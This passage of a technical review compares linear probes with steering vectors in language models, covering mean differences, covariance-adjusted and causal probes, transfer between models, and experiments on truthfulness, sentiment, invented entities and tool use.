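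Shafran and Geva found that capacity was concentrated in few directions. They measured this with an effective number of directions, which would equal n if the output were equally sensitive to n directions and insensitive to the rest. Out of several thousand dimensions, the median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model. For steps of equal length, mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions and 26% more than probes. The formula also predicted the total change in the model's output well over a wide range of strengths.

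This is better evidence than Venkatesh and Kurapath's that many directions have almost no effect on later layers, because it comes from the Jacobian rather than from how hidden states vary. But the sensitive directions change with the context, so a direction that has little effect after one prompt may matter after another.

Alignment also varied greatly between token positions. Shafran and Geva took the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", added the mean difference for green at different tokens, and estimated how much this changed the probability of "green" as the next word. Capacity was more than three times as high at the last token as at earlier ones. But alignment was only 0.14 at the last token, compared with 0.88 at the earlier token "green", so the estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the last token.

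A larger test added mean differences on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. The gain in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low, while low alignment could make the concept less likely. The formula guarantees that a low factor reduces the effect of very small steps. The test showed that the pattern also holds for steps of a practical size, and that the factors vary enough between contexts to make a large difference.

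### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

If probes steer badly because they include directions that later layers don't use, removing those directions should help. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged the sensitivity of the next few predictions over many examples and kept the 128 directions to which the predictions were most sensitive. They then trained a linear probe in the usual way, but projected its weights back onto these 128 directions after every training step. They call the result a causal probe.

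The steering score was the harmonic mean of concept expression and fluency in the generated text, so a vector could not score well if it ruined the text. The best strength for each direction was chosen on separate prompts. Causal probes had a higher median steering score than ordinary probes, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Their median detection accuracy was lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

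Restricting the probes raised detection errors from 6.2% to 9.6% of the examples, an increase of more than half. Ordinary probes evidently gained some of their accuracy from directions with little effect on the output. The restriction could also have improved steering partly because a probe with only 128 free directions is less able to fit noise in the training examples. Causal probes often steered about as well as mean differences, so the restriction mostly helped probes catch up with that method and did not produce a clearly better steering vector.

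### Must the mean difference steer best?

Probes tilt away from the mean difference to suppress noise, but this doesn't imply that the mean difference is the better steering vector. Suppose the later layers compute a score r·h from the hidden state h, and the model's output depends on this score. Adding a vector u of length 1 to h changes the score by r·u, which is largest when u points in the same direction as r. If the later layers compute the same score as the best probe, then adding a vector in the probe's direction increases that score more than adding any other vector of the same length.

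The table shows how much three possible scores change per unit of length in the earlier example, where the mean difference points along (1, 0) and the best probe points along (1, −0.9).

| Score that later layers compute, r | Step along the mean difference | Step along the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9) | 1 | 1.35 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.74 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | −0.59 |

Training a model to predict text favours accurate use of concepts, and therefore scores that suppress noise, as the best probe does. But other noise may affect the same computation, and later layers use the hidden state for many purposes at once. Which row is closest to reality depends on the model and the concept.

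Belrose uses the last row in a different argument for the mean difference, in a post on the blog of the research group EleutherAI. We may not know r, and our labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. The argument assumes only that the model's score, plus a suitable constant, predicts our labels better than a constant guess does. Then r·Δμ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the average score of the positive examples would be no higher than that of the negative ones, and for the usual convex losses a constant would predict the labels at least as well.

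So adding the mean difference Δμ always moves the model's score in the intended direction. For any vector that is not a positive multiple of Δμ, some r meets the assumption but has a score that does not rise when we add the vector. For example, the score (1, 2) in the table meets the assumption, with an AUROC of about 0.69, but a step along the best probe lowers it.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. If we shrink r by any factor, it is still slightly better than a constant, so the guaranteed effect can be arbitrarily small. The argument also assumes that the later layers compute one linear score, and it leaves out side effects. The argument is a good reason to choose the mean difference when we know little about the later layers, but it isn't evidence that the mean difference works best in a particular model.

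The mean difference may also be preferable because it can have fewer side effects. If the second coordinate in the example represents some other property of the text, a step along the probe changes that property, while a step along the mean difference does not. The probe step also produces less typical hidden states, because it raises the first coordinate while lowering the second, and the two usually rise and fall together. We can measure how unusual a step v is, in within-class standard deviations, by √(v·Σ^(−1)v). A step of length 1 is 2.3 standard deviations along the mean difference and 3.2 along the probe.

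If we hold this measure fixed instead of the ordinary length, a step along the mean difference raises even the probe's own score more than any other step, whatever Σ is. In the example, it raises the score only about 2% more than the probe direction does. Only experiments can show whether less typical hidden states actually cause more side effects.

### Two maps from a probe to a steering vector

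Two formulas turn a probe w into a steering vector. In the last layer, Park and colleagues multiply w by Cov(γ)^(−1), the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. The formula from neuroimaging multiplies w by Σ_h, the covariance of the hidden states. Both apply to the context vector, so we can ask when they agree.

The answer is a deduction from the two formulas, not an experimental finding. They give the same direction for every possible probe only if

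Σ_h = c·Cov(γ)^(−1)

for some positive number c. If two invertible matrices turn every vector into parallel results, one must be a multiple of the other. For a single concept, the two maps can agree without this condition.

For example, in the model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", suppose that the log-odds of female and the log-odds of French are uncorrelated across a collection of texts and each have a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of the context vectors then has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which makes it proportional to Cov(γ)^(−1). Multiplying the probe for sex, (1, 0), by either matrix gives a vector in the pure steering direction, (1, −1).

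Suppose that French texts are more often about men, so that the log-odds of female and French have a correlation of −0.5. The rows of Σ_h become (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 3), and the map turns (1, 0) into (1, −1.5). Adding this vector raises the log-odds of female by 1 but lowers those of French by 0.5. Cov(γ)^(−1) still gives (1, −1), because the vocabulary has not changed. So the neuroimaging formula reproduces correlations between concepts in the texts, while Park and colleagues' formula depends on how concepts combine in the vocabulary.

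Neither formula takes account of what happens between a middle layer and the output. Shafran and Geva's method does, since it finds the direction whose effects on the logits best match the concept's words. Apart from a small term that keeps the calculation stable, it multiplies a vector for the concept by the inverse of

G = JᵀFJ

where F is a matrix that depends only on the current next-word probabilities. In the last layer, J is simply the table of unembedding vectors, and G is the probability-weighted covariance matrix from dual steering. This makes G a natural counterpart of Park and colleagues' matrix for middle layers, but it depends on the prompt through both J and F.

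That dependence was large in practice. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosines below 0.2, even in later layers. The cosines may exaggerate the disagreement, because two directions can differ mainly in components that barely affect the output. Shafran and Geva therefore also tested directions from one context in another, where they kept from under 10% to about 40% of the alignment of the best local direction. These results are good evidence that no single matrix turns every probe in a middle layer into the best steering vector for all prompts. A fixed vector could still work moderately well on many prompts, since the local directions can share a weak common component.

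## Experiments that compare probe directions with steering directions

If we compute a probe and a steering vector from the same hidden states, we can test how well each one detects a concept and how well each one steers the model. Researchers first did this for truthfulness. In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*) and Marks and Tegmark each compared a trained probe with the mean difference, and both found that the mean difference can steer better. Later researchers tested more concepts and paid more attention to side effects. They mostly agree that the best probe is not the best steering vector, but disagree about how much worse it steers.

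### Five hundred concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma-2 models from 2024. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary answers. The researchers used these texts to compute a mean difference and train a probe at two layers of each model.

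To test steering, the researchers added each vector to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it fitted the request and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. For each concept, the researchers used half of the requests to choose the best steering strength and the other half to measure the score.

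| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction in which the positive texts vary most | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| One vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well. The mean difference steered better at all four layers, but neither steered well. The ratings are whole numbers, so an answer scores either 0 or at least 1. This means that at most 24% of the answers steered with the mean difference, and at most 10% of those steered with the probe, were acceptable on all three counts. A written instruction scored 0.894.

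The probe's accuracy did not help it steer, since a direction that detected concepts poorly steered just as well. But the last row shows that one direction can do both well. Wu and colleagues trained the vector in that row both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more probable. It detected concepts almost as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well as the mean difference. Evidently, many directions can separate the two groups of texts, and ordinary probe training does not select for one that steers well.

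The detection scores may be equal partly because the data is easy. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the ordinary ones, so style alone could reveal the label. A classifier that only counted words, without using hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.914, which leaves little room for one direction to score higher than another.

### A path from the probe to the mean difference

Comparing two directions shows which one steers better, but not whether a third would beat both. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a whole path of directions:

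w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)^(−1) Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number. With a small λ, the probe corrects for noise. As λ grows, the correction shrinks and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the earlier example with variances of 1, a covariance of 0.9 and a mean difference of (2, 0), w_λ points along (1 + λ, −0.9). Its angle with the mean difference is 42 degrees at λ = 0, 24 degrees at λ = 1 and 5 degrees at λ = 10.

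Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class, which is 1 in this example. They tested 13 values of λ from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference, in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to that of the most probable wrong one. For sentiment, the probe used the first 120 words of Yelp reviews. The steering prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

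One direction could outperform another simply by disturbing the model more. To prevent that, Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions equally on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They set this change at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.002, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53% of the time.

Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance estimate is too unreliable for a full correction, so the best probe used only a partial one.

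How well a probe steered, compared with the mean difference, depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had 21% of the mean difference's effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. For sentiment, the best probe in each model had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's effect, and an intermediate direction had a larger effect than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose the intermediate direction using half of the held-out reviews. On the other half, it steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference.

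Much of this follows if only the part of a vector along the mean difference affects the behaviour. The most covariance-adjusted directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed them to be just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which was not enough to compensate. This assumption predicted the shape of the steering curve well, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00. It underestimated the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment, so something at right angles to the mean difference must steer sentiment too.

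The account also assumes that the mean difference is the direction that matters for steering, which an explanation of steering would have to show. In Gemma, the mean difference clearly contains much besides the concept. It steered both truthfulness and sentiment, but its AUROC as a probe was only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. The cosines with Gemma's mean difference are therefore low along the whole path, and the predictions for Gemma were too low.

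Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes. In four of these 59, the range of best steering directions overlapped with the range of best probes but extended further towards the mean difference. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The order was the same in the four cases where they could run a comparable test by rotating the hidden state instead of adding a vector. This is strong evidence that the order is consistent along this path. Trained probes can lie off the path, so their results may differ.

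### Using the same texts for both tests

The sentiment probe's input was 120 words of a review, while the steered model's was 24 words and a closing phrase. To test whether this mattered, Sadeghi and Becker recomputed all the sentiment directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt. The table gives the effect of the direction at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect, before and after each change, and the best ranges after it.

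| Concept | Model | Effect at τ, different texts | Effect at τ, same texts | Detects best, same texts | Steers best, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21% | 29% | τ to 3τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% | τ to 3τ | 100τ |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% | 0.3τ to τ | 3τ to 10τ |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76% | 22% | 32τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% | 3τ to 10τ | 32τ to 316τ |
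| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% | 3τ | 10τ to the mean difference |

The order of the best ranges stayed the same in all six cases, but the sizes of the effects changed. For sentiment, as for truthfulness, the direction at τ now steers much less strongly than the mean difference. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Most of the apparent difference between the two concepts therefore came from the texts.

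The 22% for LLaMA probably makes probes look weaker than they are. The best detector had moved to 32τ, much closer to the mean difference, and probably steered better than the direction at τ. The control also shortened the texts used to find the sentiment directions, so it changed more than one thing.

Gemma's 130% shows that a probe can steer better than the mean difference. Removing the instruction lowered the mean difference's effect on truthfulness from 0.56 to 0.19, while the effect at τ fell only from about 0.36 to 0.25. A direction between 3τ and 10τ steered better still. With this control, the best probe is still not the best steering vector, but the mean difference does not always steer better than the probe.

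### Carrying directions from one model to another

Two models have different hidden states, often with different numbers of dimensions, so a direction from one has no immediate meaning in the other. Sadeghi and Becker connected each pair of models by running both on the same 12,800 neutral texts and fitting two linear maps, one in each direction:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c and h_A ≈ N h_B + d

Steering vectors and probes transform differently between models, as they do under a change of coordinates within one model. A steering vector v becomes Mv in model B, while a probe w becomes Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped. The only difference from a change of coordinates is that N is not an exact inverse of M.

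Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the amount by which the target model's own probe exceeded the chance AUROC of 0.5. For example, a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.88 in a model whose own probe reaches 0.96 keeps 0.38/0.46, or 83%. Transferred steering vectors, which were mean differences, kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector. Probes kept more than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which covered two concepts and six ordered pairs of models.

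These percentages are biased towards probes because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe can lose much of its ability to separate the classes while its AUROC falls only a little. When separation is measured in standard deviations between the two classes, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of it, and the number of comparisons in which they did better than steering vectors fell from 11 to nine. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral ones, which may have harmed steering more than detection. The 12 comparisons involve only three models, so the claim that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed is plausible but not well established.

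The transfers clearly show that probes and steering vectors need different maps. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma with the map for steering vectors, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of their performance. When they transferred Gemma's mean differences to the other models with the map for probes, these kept between −13% and 7% of their effect. The correct map gave better steering in all 12 comparisons.

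A transferred steering vector can steer effectively without resembling the target model's own vector. For sentiment, the two vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred to Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's mean difference contains a large component mostly unrelated to sentiment, and this component largely determines the cosine.

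### Readable but hard to steer

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B questions about invented places and things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated these questions perfectly from questions about real ones, but the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. The mean difference between the two groups also separated them perfectly, yet adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse less often.

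Galeone and colleagues summarise the gap between detection and control as the angle between two directions, both built from unembedding vectors. Their detection direction is the average vector of "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" minus the average of "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". Their refusal direction is the average of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The cosine between them was 0.12, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. In Gemma-2-2B, two unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

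This comparison involves neither a trained probe nor a steering vector computed from hidden states. The cosine may also reflect the choice of words more than the models themselves. "I" has a positive weight in both directions and "The" has a negative weight in both, while "It" has a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. If all the word vectors were equally long and perpendicular to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The overlap could explain why the cosine was similar in models with different vocabularies, and why it was almost identical before and after Gemma-2-2B was trained to follow instructions (0.1197 and 0.1200).

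The word lists matter less for the cosine of −0.06 between the mean difference and the refusal direction, which supports the view that these two directions are nearly unrelated. However, the two detection directions were also nearly at right angles to each other, with a cosine of 0.11, even though Galeone and colleagues report that both detected invented entities almost perfectly. The angle between a steering vector and any one detection direction therefore can't establish whether detection and steering directions are related.

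They contrast this with output format. When they asked for data in JSON, a standard text format, Gemma-2-2B always put its answer in a code block. They took the unembedding vector of the opening brace, "{", and subtracted the unembedding vector of the marks that open a code block. This vector distinguished the two formats in the hidden states. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the code block from every answer, which none of 100 random vectors did.

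Here the same vector is used for both "detection" and "control", so the cosine between them is 1 by definition. When Galeone and colleagues computed a separate direction from the hidden states for the two formats, it was nearly at right angles to the vector that steered successfully. Measured this way, the cosine is similar for the steerable behaviour and the one that is hard to steer, and Galeone and colleagues conclude that it does not predict steerability.

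The paper's steering results are also better than its title suggests. The detection direction built from cautious opening words reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% and did not make the model refuse any of the 50 questions about real entities. On a smaller set of 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 questions without steering, 17 with this direction, 16 with the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it, and 18 with a mixture of the two.

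Steering with the mixture, which was tilted 15 degrees from the detection direction, also raised refusals on harder questions, from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. On these questions, Galeone and colleagues compared the mixture only with no steering. Since the unmixed direction had done almost as well on the 20 questions, the result does not show that tilting it towards refusal helped.

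Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. They told Llama-3.1-70B to begin each step of a solution with a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code". Under the "Code" heading, the model could write a program and have it run. They recorded the hidden states at layer 45 for the mark that introduces each heading, then computed several directions that distinguish reasoning steps from code steps. They scaled the vectors to the same length and added each one to the model's hidden states while it solved 200 maths problems.

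| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Tool calls per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Mean difference, adjusted for each coordinate's variance | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Trained probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Random vector | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5% |

Compared with the random vector, the mean difference reduced tool calls by 86%, while the probe reduced them by 26%. The model was equally accurate with both. The direction in the second row corrects for part of the noise by rescaling each coordinate. It detects slightly better than the mean difference and steers somewhat less well, as expected from Sadeghi and Becker's path.

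The vectors in this experiment may represent something narrower than "tool use", since they all come from headings. Chen and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by computing a mean-difference vector from one output format and applying it in another. A vector from ordinary headings removed 64% of tool calls when the model had to write its steps in JSON, but a vector from the JSON format removed only 16% of tool calls when the model used ordinary headings. The vectors therefore affect more than the literal heading, but their effect depends on the format.

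### Steerable but not readable

In some experiments, steering works but reading fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested function vectors on 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average hidden state of the last token over 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the average over 15 prompts without them. A task counted as steerable in a model if adding the vector gave an average accuracy above 10%.

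For reading, the study mainly used the logit lens, which applies the model's output head to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if it were the context vector, to score every possible next token. A task counted as decodable if, at some layer of the unsteered model, the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of the questions.

Of the 72 combinations of task and model, ten were steerable but not decodable, and only three were decodable but not steerable. This seems to contradict the studies in which probes succeed and steering is weak, but the logit lens is not a trained probe, and it can miss information that a middle layer represents in different coordinates from the last layer. The study tested for this by learning a scale and an offset for each coordinate at each layer, which closed only one of the 14 gaps it examined. The non-linear probes mentioned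 earlier did better, but still failed in half of the ten cases that were steerable but not decodable.

The larger problem is that the two tests measure different things. Suppose the prompt is "antonym(hot) =" and the model does not answer correctly without examples. A function vector might only make the model carry out the task, leaving later layers to find "cold". The logit lens tests whether "cold" is readable in a run where the model may never find it. This explanation is consistent with the results by layer, since the vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32.

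The scoring rules also differ. For most tasks, a steered model passed if the correct answer appeared anywhere in its next five tokens, while the logit lens score used only the next token. If the correct answer was "cold", a model that wrote "the word cold" would pass the first test but could fail the second.

The study gives good evidence that a vector can start a computation whose result is not yet readable, but it does not show that a model can be steered towards a concept that no probe can detect. To test that, the researchers would have to train a probe to recognise the task, such as "give the antonym", instead of the answer.

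### What each experiment held constant

The experiments differ in so many ways that their numbers are not directly comparable.

| Study | Concept | Layer | Directions or methods compared | Control for side effects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 500 concepts in text | Two layers in each of two models | Trained probe and mean difference | Score includes relevance and fluency | Equal detection, but the mean difference steers better |
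| Sadeghi and Becker | Truthfulness and sentiment | 44% of the way through the model, then ten depths | 14 directions from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference | Equal change in predictions on unrelated text | Best steering is closer to the mean difference |
| Galeone and colleagues | Invented entities | Steering at layers 20 to 25 | Two directions from lists of words, and a mean difference | Count of refusals on real questions | Perfect detection, but steering only partly works |
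| Chen and colleagues | Code or reasoning step | Layer 45 | Trained probe and mean difference | Equal vector length, with accuracy reported | Perfect probe steers much less than the mean difference |
| *Steerable but Not Decodable* | 12 tasks | Best layer for each method | Output head for reading, mean difference for steering | Accuracy on the same task, compared with no steering | Ten of 72 cases are steerable but not decodable |

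Controlling for side effects matters most for measuring how much worse a probe steers. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, so Chen and colleagues may have tested the probe at too low a strength for a fair comparison. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, however, the probe needed only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength of the mean difference to cause the same side effects. If Llama-3.1-70B is similar, raising the probe's strength by that much would not close the gap in tool calls.

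Even Sadeghi and Becker's control measures only changes to the next word on neutral sentences, not damage to a long answer or to the task itself. The ratings Wu and colleagues used cover whole answers but combine the intended effect and the damage in a single score. A better experiment would use both controls, with directions from the same texts and token positions.

### A different direction or none

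When adding a probe's weights to a model's activations has little effect, a different direction may work better, or no single direction may work. In most of these experiments, a different direction worked better. In the tool-use study, for example, adding the mean difference steered the model when adding the probe's weights could not.

Sadeghi and Becker's measurements at different depths include a likely example of the second kind. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe and the steering effect of the mean difference for LLaMA. Sadeghi and Becker set the permitted side effect separately for each layer.

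| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

At layer 28, a probe could still detect whether an answer was true, but steering with the mean difference hardly affected which answer the model preferred. Even the direction along the path that did best on half of the held-out questions had an effect of only 0.053 on the other half. In contrast, steering sentiment at the same layer roughly tripled the odds of a positive word.

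The softmax formula suggests why. Close to the output, adding a fixed vector changes the scores of the possible next words in much the same way after every prompt. This is enough to steer sentiment, because words such as "great" are positive in almost any review. True answers have no such words in common, since "yes" may be true for one question and false for the next. For any single question, we could still find a vector late in the model that favours the correct word over a wrong one, but there is probably no vector that does this for every question.

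Whether a direction counts as effective can also depend on how many correct answers we are willing to lose. In a third experiment, Sadeghi and Becker asked the three models 4,000 factual questions, many of them obscure, and computed a mean difference between questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts and those it answered correctly at least once. Adding this direction should make a model say "I don't know" more often. In LLaMA, it replaced another 44% of the wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, but only another 5% of those it repeated at least four times in five further attempts. At four times the strength, it replaced another 40% of these confident errors with "I don't know", but also 33% of the correct answers.

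On this task, probe directions steered Qwen and Gemma almost as well as the mean difference did. In LLaMA, steering with the probe removed 32% of the model's uncertain errors, compared with 44% for the mean difference. The mean difference also had little effect on confident errors, so the choice of the probe direction does not explain the weak effect there.

None of these studies searched all directions, which would be necessary to show that no direction works. A failure with one well-motivated vector is only weak evidence that no other would work. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, adding the mean difference for invented entities reduced refusals, while adding a direction built from a few cautious opening words increased them.
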